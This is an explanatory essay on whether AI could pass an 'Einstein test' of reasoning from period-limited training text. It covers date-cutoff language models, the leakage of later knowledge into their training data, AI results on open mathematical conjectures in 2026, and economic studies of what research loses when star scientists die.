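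The training data of a model limited to text up to 1901 would include Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's failed attempt to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, but not Lorentz's 1904 paper. To reach special relativity, the model would mainly have to question the assumption that time is the same for everyone. Reaching general relativity from text up to 1911 depends more on long mathematical work, which AI has recently become very good at, so that test may be easier for a machine.

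The Huxiu article predicts that a model would fail the 1901 test. It argues that the model would notice contradictions in the old physics but try to fix them within the old framework, because its sense of what is reasonable comes from its training texts. Most physicists at the time did the same, and they had learned from those texts too. But so had Einstein, so the argument doesn't show that learning from old physics puts the new idea out of reach. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, also argues, using general relativity, that language models lack the mechanism for such a leap. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar case using Max Planck's discovery that matter exchanges energy in small packets.

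### Models of 1900 and 1905

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried the experiment with a date-limited model called Machina Mirabilis. It has about 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pre-1900 text. He hoped it would come up with quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity.

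*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) describes the results, drawing on a feature by Philip Ball in *Nature*. Hla told the model about phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a passenger in a lift who can't tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor. On the photoelectric effect, the model once answered that light breaks up into a multitude of independent pulses. This sounds close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets, now called photons.

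Such answers were rare, and the model did not build on them. It usually failed. It wrote plausible physics in the language of the period, but mostly by imitating old texts, with little grasp of how the phenomena fitted together.

Even the good answer is less impressive than it sounds. Einstein's proposal came with an equation for the greatest energy an ejected electron can have:

K = hν − W

Here ν is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant, and W is the energy needed to escape from the metal. According to the equation, bluer light releases faster electrons, while brighter light only releases more of them. Robert Millikan confirmed the predicted relation about ten years later. The phrase "independent pulses" offers no measurable prediction. The idea was also available in old books, since Isaac Newton thought of light as particles and Christiaan Huygens described it as a series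 of pulses. If a model produces enough answers, some of them will sound prophetic to a reader who knows the later physics.

With the lift thought experiment, however, Hla gave the model the starting point of general relativity. Einstein thought of a falling observer in 1907 and later called it the happiest thought of his life. A good answer would therefore have shown less than it seemed to, and failure despite such a large hint is a poor result for this model.

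In one respect, though, the model had a harder task than Einstein. Planck introduced his constant, h, in December 1900, after the model's cutoff, so the training text didn't include the h needed for the equation. Hla's later model, *GPT-1905*, removes this disadvantage. It has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. According to its description, that text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon.

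The model's training texts are English books and newspapers. Einstein, Planck and many of the physicists they were answering published in German, and the newspapers of 1904 reported little about electrodynamics. The training data is therefore enormous but probably includes little of what Einstein read. A proper Einstein test would need the physics journals in several languages, and collecting them is a job for the committee's historians and librarians as much as for its AI experts.

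### Keeping later knowledge out

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested a simpler alternative to training a model from scratch on old text, which is to ask a modern model to pretend that it is 1914. Prompting did not produce convincing imitations. Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers contained disclaimers, such as a remark that the model was not familiar with something "as of 1914". Further training on old texts helped, but readers could still tell the results from real period texts. The only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism was to train a new model on period text alone. The study's example, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, would have cost about $1,440 in rented computing.

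That guarantee holds only if the texts are as old as labeled. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (April 2026) presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They knew of no larger date-limited model. Among other uses, they proposed testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as the 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

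Leakage here means later knowledge getting into the training text. It can come from a modern document with the wrong date in its catalogue entry, or from a recent editor's introduction to an old book. A program built to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases missed some. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of the model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The larger version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

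Modern knowledge can also leak in after the main training. A date-limited model has to learn to hold a conversation, and the usual examples come from modern chat assistants. Levine and colleagues began instead with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one modern Claude model to grade the answers and another to hold practice conversations. The grading visibly changed the smaller version, which began writing in the style of internet lists. This probably didn't teach the model any physics, but a grader whose training included relativity could unintentionally reward answers that lean towards it.

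Researchers check for leaks by measuring how much a model is surprised by later events. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the surprise in bits is

−log₂(probability).

A word with a probability of one in eight therefore carries 3 bits of surprise. Researchers add up the bits in a passage and divide by its length in bytes to get an average they can compare across passages. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

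*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces a model called TypewriterLM, adds a more direct check. It asks the model a question about each of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A right answer about an event after 1913 is a sign that later text leaked into the training data. TypewriterLM's cutoff is only two years later than the one Hassabis proposed, so the model is close to what his test would need.

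These checks work well for ordinary history but are less reassuring for an Einstein test, because one stray sentence about curved spacetime could reveal the answer without noticeably changing an average over thousands of events. The committee would also have to search the training text for the particular discovery, including paraphrases of it.

A model's training text may also cover too little of the years just before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text ends in 1840. Its creators tested it on later histories that describe events year by year, and found that its predictions gradually got worse, starting with events before 1840. Much of the training text on the Qing dynasty came from court chronicles that end in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856.

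Physics journals publish new results quickly, but textbooks and reviews take years to cover them. If a model's training data ended in 1911, it would include many accounts of the physics of the 1880s but few of the papers from 1905 onwards, which the model would need most. Repeating the recent papers during training might help, but the committee would then be pointing the model towards the answer.

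### Why the models are weak

There isn't much old text to train on. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as much as the 1930 model had and nearly 700 times as much as Machina Mirabilis. Developers can't produce more text from the period, and moving the cutoff back to 1911 removes two decades of publishing from the 1930 collection.

Text quality is also a problem. Everything from before 1931 started on paper, and software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the test.

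To separate the effect of the training text from that of the model's design, they also trained a "modern twin" with the same structure and amount of computation, but on text from today's web. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers the twin to other researchers for comparisons. The 1930 model did worse than its twin on standard tests overall. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were about equally good at basic language and arithmetic. This suggests that an early cutoff does not by itself make a model incapable of reasoning. But the twin is far behind the best models of 2026, so matching it would not be enough.

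Programming gives some idea of what the older model can do with unfamiliar material. Levine and colleagues gave date-limited models a few examples of code in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new programs. The models succeeded only with very short programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing one character, a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests the model had some notion of an inverse operation, but rediscovering relativity would be far harder.

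Performance improved slowly with model size. The team planned to build a model at the level of 2020's GPT-3. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model comparable to the original 2022 ChatGPT, which nobody would have expected to discover general relativity.

Current models are much better at physics. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that had been marked wrong on six widely used physics tests, and found only 12 real physics errors. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that leading models' scores rose from as low as 30% to as high as 94% after the researchers corrected the questions. But these models can't take the Einstein test for relativity, because their training data describes the theory many thousands of times. Models trained without those descriptions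 are too weak to have a chance of passing. Better scans and text in more languages will narrow this gap, but the supply of text from 1911 is fixed.

### What a pass or a failure would prove

For the moment, a failure proves very little. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that today's methods can produce Einstein's kind of reasoning in a large enough model. Suppose also that a model with only 3 billion parameters would pass the test one time in a hundred even if they can. After a failure, the chance falls only to

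(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.7%.

The numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any model with almost no chance of passing. A failure by a much stronger model would give a different result.

*The Einstein Test* agrees that failing is weaker evidence than passing, because an AI that needs modern amounts of data might fail on old texts and still make discoveries today. But it considers the shortage of data only a partial excuse. People become intelligent on far less text than any language model uses, which suggests that the design of the brain matters more than the amount of reading.

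A rough calculation supports them. Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 900 million words in twenty years. Machina Mirabilis was trained on around twenty times as much, and Einstein was only 26 in 1905. He had also spent those years seeing, handling and building things, and the authors would allow an AI simulated senses for the same reason. Still, if a method needs thousands of times more text than a person to reach the same understanding, that might matter in new fields where little text exists.

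A pass would be much stronger evidence, provided nothing had leaked. Suppose there is a 10% chance before the test that a system reasons like Einstein, that a system that does so passes half the time, and that leaks and hints let 5% of other systems pass. A pass then raises the chance from 10% to about 53%. If the committee could reduce the rate of false passes to 0.5%, a pass would raise it to about 92%. Most of the test's value therefore depends on the tedious work of checking dates, footnotes and the wording of questions for leaks and hints.

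Even with a perfectly clean collection of texts, the test would still involve hindsight. The committee chooses relativity because it knows that relativity was there to find and that the evidence available in 1905 was enough. A working scientist doesn't know this in advance. Hundreds of puzzles were open in 1905, and many of them led nowhere or had dull explanations. Part of Einstein's achievement was choosing the right ones, and a test that supplies the question doesn't measure that skill. A test could include it by giving the system fifty open questions from the period, most without a known answer, and tracking which ones it spent its time on. This would be slow and expensive, but it would partly address Wolf's complaint about exams.

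### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A simpler experiment avoids old texts altogether. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan asked whether a model that learns to predict the movements of planets also discovers the law behind them. They trained it on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them.

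The model became very good at predicting where the planets would go next. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a simple formula that fit its answers. If the model had discovered Newton's law, the program should have found the formula above. Instead, it found a different wrong formula for each group of planetary systems.

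This is not so strange, because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing about gravity. A planet alone with its star moves in an ellipse, and anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's speed along it can predict its next position. Johannes Kepler described this motion in the early 1600s, decades before Newton explained it by a force. The model had probably learned something like a set of good rules for continuing a curve. Newton's law is valuable because it also covers tides, comets and falling apples, but training did not reward the model for finding something so general.

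In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that people often go from making good predictions to understanding what causes them. The study tested only whether AI models had done this so far, which leaves open whether they could. The model was also specialised and trained only on orbits. A large language model might do better simply because Newton's work was in its training data, but then the test would no longer show whether it could find the law for itself.

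In the Einstein test, experts have to examine a system's theory as well as its predictions. A model with a 1911 knowledge cutoff might correctly calculate the slow drift in Mercury's orbit from a formula that fits Mercury and nothing else. Several astronomers of the time proposed explanations of roughly this kind, including a slight change to the exponent of distance in Newton's law of gravitation. Zhang reports a related proposal to judge AI systems by the simplicity of their theories and the range of facts they explain, as well as by their accuracy. General relativity would do very well on range. Whether it counts as simple depends on how simplicity is measured, since its main equation fits on one line but takes a long course in geometry to understand.

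### Discoveries that are new to the model

Researchers can also test modern models by choosing discoveries that the models are less likely to recognise. Mishra and colleagues attempt this with the reworded puzzles in AInstein. They score each answer separately on whether it addresses the problem and whether it matches what the original researchers did.

The models found a solution to more than 70% of the problems but strictly matched the published one in fewer than 19%. If they had been reciting from memory, the two figures should have been much closer, so the gap suggests that they were solving the problems themselves. A test that accepted only the published solutions would therefore have marked most of their successes as failures. This problem is smaller in physics, where two correct theories of the same thing tend to be equivalent, than in engineering, where many designs can do the same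 job.

The 70% figure calls for some caution, because a proposal can address a problem on paper but fail when built. The models' failures may be more relevant to Einstein's case. They did well with familiar methods but poorly when the solution required an idea from another field. General relativity depended on such an idea, the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had studied but very few physicists had used.

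Testing a model on an unpublished discovery guards against recall better than rewording a known one. In February 2025, Google reported that its Co-Scientist system had reproduced a finding that the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had not yet published. They had been studying how certain pieces of DNA spread to many unrelated species of bacteria. The DNA makes its own protein shell but has no way of getting into a new cell. After years of work, Penadés's group had found that it uses tails taken from various viruses, and that each tail fits different bacteria. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a short introduction and the question, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first.

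The 2026 version of the Einstein test describes this result as a proof of concept. Others were less impressed after learning that the group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had access to it. The missing step was that the tails could come from viruses of different species. Penadés told New Scientist that all the information had already been published and that the system had put it together.

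Comparing two days with several years is also misleading, because the group spent much of that time on experiments to test the idea, and Co-Scientist did none. It also received a well-chosen question from people who already knew the answer. Combining published findings is still useful, and scientists do it too. Einstein combined known facts in 1905, but he also had to give up an assumption that almost everybody shared, and the bacterial hypothesis required no such step.

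Benrimoh and colleagues propose a final stage without the disguise. A system that had passed the historical test would receive everything people know today and try to make a new breakthrough. The committee would begin with mathematics and physics, where experts can verify a solution, and move on to medical or political problems that may have more than one good answer. The answer couldn't leak, because no one would have written it down, but the committee would also have nothing to compare the system's answer with. If the system failed, nobody could say whether the problem had a solution. Checking a new theory in physics might require another eclipse or a new particle accelerator, whereas a computer can check a formal proof in mathematics.

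## Whether solving open problems in mathematics amounts to reasoning like a top scientist

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades. If an "Einstein-in-a-box" only had to be good at difficult reasoning, these results would nearly prove that one is possible. But Thomas Wolf and Tom Zahavy had already argued that difficult reasoning was not Einstein's greatest strength. The 2026 results weaken their argument for mathematics but leave most of it intact for physics.

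### The good student and the missing jump

In March 2025, Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that people are wrong to picture Newton and Einstein as scaled-up good students. He attributed most of a century's scientific progress to one or two changes of outlook a year, each starting when somebody doubts what everyone has learned. One of his examples is CRISPR, which biologists had long regarded as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. He thought the language models of the time mostly filled gaps between things people already knew.

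He also named achievements that would not change his mind. He expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but did not count that as a paradigm shift. He also did not count "move 37", a celebrated move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, because the rules of Go had already defined the problem. He told an audience that inventing such a game was the bigger challenge (Fortune, 2025). His standard for mathematics was to connect unrelated fields in a way that opens a fruitful new area of research. He wrote this a year before the big results, so he did not raise the bar in response to them.

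Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more technical version of the complaint. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans:

| Kind of reasoning | Starts from | Arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag | These beans are white |
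| Induction | These beans are from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from this bag |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction produces a guess, which in science may be a new law. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

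His evidence is the history of general relativity. Induction needs data, and the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. Experiments had shown that a body's resistance to being pushed matches its response to gravity to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, was 43 seconds of arc a century, less than a ten-millionth of a full turn per orbit. Astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A neural network learns by reducing its errors, so a network that predicted orbits with Newton's laws would have had almost nothing to correct. A system designed to favor short explanations might also have selected Vulcan, since adding a planet is simpler than adopting a new geometry.

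Deduction could have played a larger part in the discovery of general relativity. Zahavy accepts that a model might notice the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and Maxwell's theory of fields. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, it could plausibly derive the final equations. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann came very close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. A model that avoided this mistake might have saved Einstein two years.

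But deduction can't supply its own premises. Zahavy traces the crucial premise, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, to Einstein's thought about a falling observer, which depended on imagining what the person would feel. A language model is trained on descriptions of falling, without any physical experience of it. Zahavy proposes giving AI a simulated physical world in which it can act. The system would need to cut a lift's cable and see what happened, since watching a video of the lift would not be enough. He regards DeepMind's Genie, which generates environments that respond to a user's actions, as an early step.

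Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, emphasizes the role of conviction. Einstein was sure that nature did not follow two separate sets of rules, and Michael Faraday's religious belief in a unified creation helped lead him to the electromagnetic field. Scientists can use such beliefs to decide where to look when they cannot decide from the data.

Zahavy's history is persuasive, but one historical case cannot support his claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump, and he did not test any model. Mercury's anomaly was small in absolute terms, but astronomers had measured it to within a few seconds of arc a century, so a system that compared its prediction errors with the precision of the measurements would have flagged it as serious. The data did not show whether the theory was wrong or a planet was missing.

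The remedy is also incomplete. Physicists had known since Galileo that all bodies fall alike, so a simulated lift would only show the AI a fact it had already read. Einstein's achievement was to treat this familiar coincidence as a clue. A simulator would make such a clue easier to explore, but the AI would still have to pick it out from everything else that happens in a simulated world.

### What AI proved in 2026

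Until May, mathematicians could make a similar complaint about their subject. The mathematician Daniel Litt had told Epoch AI that models "have not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". He doubted that models would speed up research much by helping to find a lemma in a paper if they couldn't also help come up with a good idea.

On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture. Later in the year AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when polynomial equations can be reversed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if a network stays connected whenever a single link is cut, one can choose loops in it so that every link lies on exactly two of them. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the model needed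 little more from people than encouragement not to give up.

In September about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours, or roughly a century of combined running time, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with extensive help from AI, proved that this can happen without any outside force. Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed within about two weeks.

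The list alone can't show what kind of reasoning these results needed, so it helps to look at a few of them more closely.

**Unit distances.** Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An ordinary square grid gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős improved on this by counting longer steps. On a large grid most points have twelve others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 6n pairs. Larger grids allow distances with even more partners, and the number of pairs grows roughly as

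n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent slowly shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this was unavoidable, so that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

The model found arrangements that do. Erdős's grid relies on the whole numbers extended with the square root of −1, a number system in which questions about sums of two squares become questions about factors. The model replaced that system with much larger ones from algebraic number theory, which contain many more steps of equal length. It used known theorems to show that suitable systems exist.

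People had supplied the question, the original grid and the theorems; the model connected them, and other mathematicians then checked the argument. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts the model's step as a significant autonomous contribution to research. Hulick (2026) reported in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result is correct but strains the field's customs for checking proofs and crediting ideas.

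This partly answers Wolf. Most specialists had believed the conjecture, so the model reached a conclusion that went against its training texts. It also applied deep number theory to geometry, although Erdős's grid had already linked the two subjects. But Erdős had already posed the question, which had two possible answers, and choosing the unpopular one takes less independence than noticing the question.

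Reshaping a space continuously may leave creases, while reshaping it smoothly leaves none. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture said that any space that can be reshaped continuously into the four-dimensional sphere can also be reshaped into it smoothly. OpenAI's six papers of 4 December disprove this by constructing spaces that can be reshaped continuously into the sphere, but only with creases.

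To disprove the conjecture, a mathematician must find a candidate space and show that no smooth reshaping could turn it into the sphere. There are infinitely many reshapings, so they can't all be checked one by one. The usual method is to find a property that smooth reshaping never changes and show that it differs between the candidate and the sphere. People had proposed candidates since the 1970s, but the best-known properties of this kind depend on two-dimensional surfaces inside the space, and a sphere has none of the right sort. An internal OpenAI model overcame this obstacle, and the main result was confirmed using the proof-checking language Lean.

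**The Riemann hypothesis.** This concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extends to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no finite value. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis says, every value of s at which the function equals zero lies on a single vertical line. The positions of these zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

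An earlier result about the zeros is better evidence about AI's ideas than the final proof. In August Anthropic presented a paper by a research version of its model Claude and described the human work behind it. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but he had to assume the hypothesis to use them. Several mathematicians later found ways to relax that assumption, and Claude built on their work. James Maynard, a leading expert on prime numbers, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

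The November proof is harder to assess. Yates (2026) reported in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude", a phrase that leaves unclear how they divided the work. Independent mathematicians checked the 17 million lines with several proof-checking programs, and all of them accepted the proof. But when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, it exceeded 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

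The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. If he is right, the proof contains something that would meet Wolf's standard. But his expectation may have been wrong, and a very long argument may be able to prove the hypothesis with familiar methods. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell which is the case. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, they can compare the ideas in the two proofs.

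### Does AI only search?

A skeptic could say that AI gets these results by trying huge numbers of possibilities until one works. That method seems best suited to finding counterexamples, because one network can refute a claim about all networks, whereas no list of examples can prove it. If AI mainly searched, counterexamples should therefore make up an unusually large share of its results.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then checked which had been resolved, when and how. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past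 decade.

OpenAI's October release has nearly the same share of counterexamples. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 among the release's 372 results, or 21%. Some of the October problems are famous enough to appear in djbinder's ranking, so the two sets probably overlap and shouldn't be treated as separate confirmations. Neither figure supports the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples.

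The share of counterexamples can't rule out search altogether, because a machine can also search for proofs by trying one line of argument after another. Finding a counterexample can also take much more than trial and error, as it did with the four-dimensional spheres. The better evidence against blind search is how little computing the October results took. OpenAI said that almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues report an average of about three hours of ordinary computing for each. The number of possible proofs grows so fast with length that three hours of undirected search would get almost nowhere. The model must be good at picking promising approaches, which is what Pinker said mattered in the search for theories.

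Most of its attempts still fail. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so its 372 results amount to a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI described 63% of those results as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. A human mathematician who fully solved 6% of a list of serious open problems would be astonishing. djbinder's figure of 32 in 100 covers everything that all the AI systems and their human partners achieved, so it is weak evidence of how often one model solves a problem it is given.

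The choice of problems also matters. Much of AI's early success came from questions that Erdős posed, which tend to be short, precise and possible to state without much theory. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians are studying what sets these questions apart to judge how AI might change the rest of mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional sphere show that AI's success no longer depends on short, elementary questions, but both problems are still precise and have answers that a computer can check.

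### Why checking matters so much

A task is verifiable if its result can be checked quickly and reliably. Formal proof is close to ideal because a program can check every step. During training, developers can reward a model for each proof that passes without waiting for a person to check it, and users can discard every failed attempt.

Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. In 3,000 attempts it has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker will discard the incorrect ones. Now suppose one in a thousand of the physical theories it proposes is true, and physicists have a rough filter that passes every true theory and 1% of the false ones. From 3,000 proposals, they would expect to keep three true theories and about thirty false ones. They would then need experiments to find out which were true, and a thousand times as many proposals would require a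 thousand times as many experiments.

Even in mathematics, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a correct proof of the wrong statement doesn't solve it. In October, 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the statements is much less work than checking the proofs, since a statement may take a page and its proof millions of lines.

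Physics has no equivalent of Lean. Newton's theory and Einstein's are both consistent pieces of mathematics, and only measurement could show which one describes the world better. Similarly, the proofs show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which treat water as continuous, can produce infinite speeds. Real water consists of molecules and can't reach those speeds. Physicists therefore learn something important about the equations from the result, but they don't discover any new behaviour of water.

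AI has contributed to theoretical physics where the work resembles mathematics. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca and colleagues worked out by hand how certain gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, interact in cases with a few particles. GPT-5.2 simplified their expressions and proposed a formula for any number of particles, another OpenAI model proved it, and the physicists checked the result. They could check it without an accelerator because the formula follows from a theory that physicists already accept. The formula is a new discovery about that theory, which makes it a different kind of discovery from Einstein's, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

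Zahavy's argument holds up best here. He proposes simulated worlds for the physical sciences and says mathematics may need a different kind of simulation, but he regards the jump itself as necessary everywhere. If Maynard is right about the August result, a language model has already produced a new idea in mathematics without a body or a simulated lift, and it is hard to argue that the design of these models rules out such ideas in general. The result would not show whether they can find the right new premise about nature, where no checker can reward them for it.

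Williams has a broader doubt, that the ability that solved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. A model might master the hardest proofs and still struggle to plan a wedding. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the experiment with simulated orbits, sees real conceptual progress in AI's recent work but thinks it still recombines existing ideas. The unit distance result fits that description well. General relativity fits it in part, because it borrowed its geometry. Recombination alone therefore does not separate AI from Einstein, whose combination was unusual because nobody had asked for it.

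### Who chose the question?

People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Paul Erdős posed his conjecture in 1946. Later mathematicians spent decades working out why the problems mattered and which related results might help. When a model is given such a problem, people have already judged it worth solving.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao worries that AI is mining the collection of good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". There would be less reason to worry if AI could already replace them with equally good ones. Tao also fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions, because even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the people who found it can develop it.

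After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replied by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. Aaronson is right that a discovery doesn't need anybody's permission. Unlike Ramanujan, however, the model did not choose what to work on, because OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems.

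Some mathematicians think that solving problems was never the main purpose of their work. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", with theorems only a part of it. Bessis says that the theorem he considers his second best takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. In such cases the creative work lies in finding the right definitions. A count of solved problems misses this work, whether a person or a machine does it.

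It can also be hard to say whose idea a result was. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It declined to count one recent solution after an author said that it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. This rule is sensible for measuring what AI can do alone, but it matters less for the speed of research, since new ideas that people and AI find together are useful whoever had them first.

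A fairer test of Wolf's claim would be to let a model propose its own definitions and conjectures and see whether mathematicians adopt them. This could take a long time. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis almost in passing, in a short paper about counting primes, and set aside the search for a proof because he did not need one for his immediate purpose. Other mathematicians took decades to learn how much depended on it.

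## What the gain or loss of top scientists has done to research

A machine that reasoned like a top scientist would speed up research only if one more exceptional mind changes what a field produces. The thought experiment assumes it does, but other people might do a missing scientist's work a little later. Because nobody can rerun the history of physics without Einstein, economists have studied natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a heart attack or a racist law suddenly removes scientists from some groups and not others.

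### When a star dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, while still doing research. Neither the eminent scientists nor their coauthors could prepare for the deaths. The study covered 5,267 coauthors at medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthor was still alive. Subtracting the matched scientists' change in output from the coauthors' change removes the effect of whatever affected both groups, such as age or a general rise in publishing.

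After a star scientist died, the coauthors' output, weighted by how often other scientists cite the journals they published in, fell by about 8%. Their output excluding papers written with the star fell by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing. The average star had 47 coauthors, so a 5% loss for each adds up to the work of about two and a half people, on top of the star's own work.

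These coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than help with the work or an influential ally. On average, more than nine years had passed since their last joint paper, so few can have been in the middle of a project with the star. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost roughly a tenth more of their output than the others did. Working at the same institution made no clear difference, and neither did the star's connections to the panels that award research grants. But Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that stars had used their influence with journal editors to help their coauthors. They also looked only at coauthors, so could not tell whether other scientists had made up for the lost output.

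Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at those other scientists. They used 452 deaths, some sudden and some after a long illness, and 3,076 narrow subfields, each consisting of papers similar to one of the star's own. For comparison they used 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. After a death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the two changes combine to give

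0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%.

This is close to the study's direct estimate of 5.2%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Both figures exclude the star's own papers, which are part of the loss.

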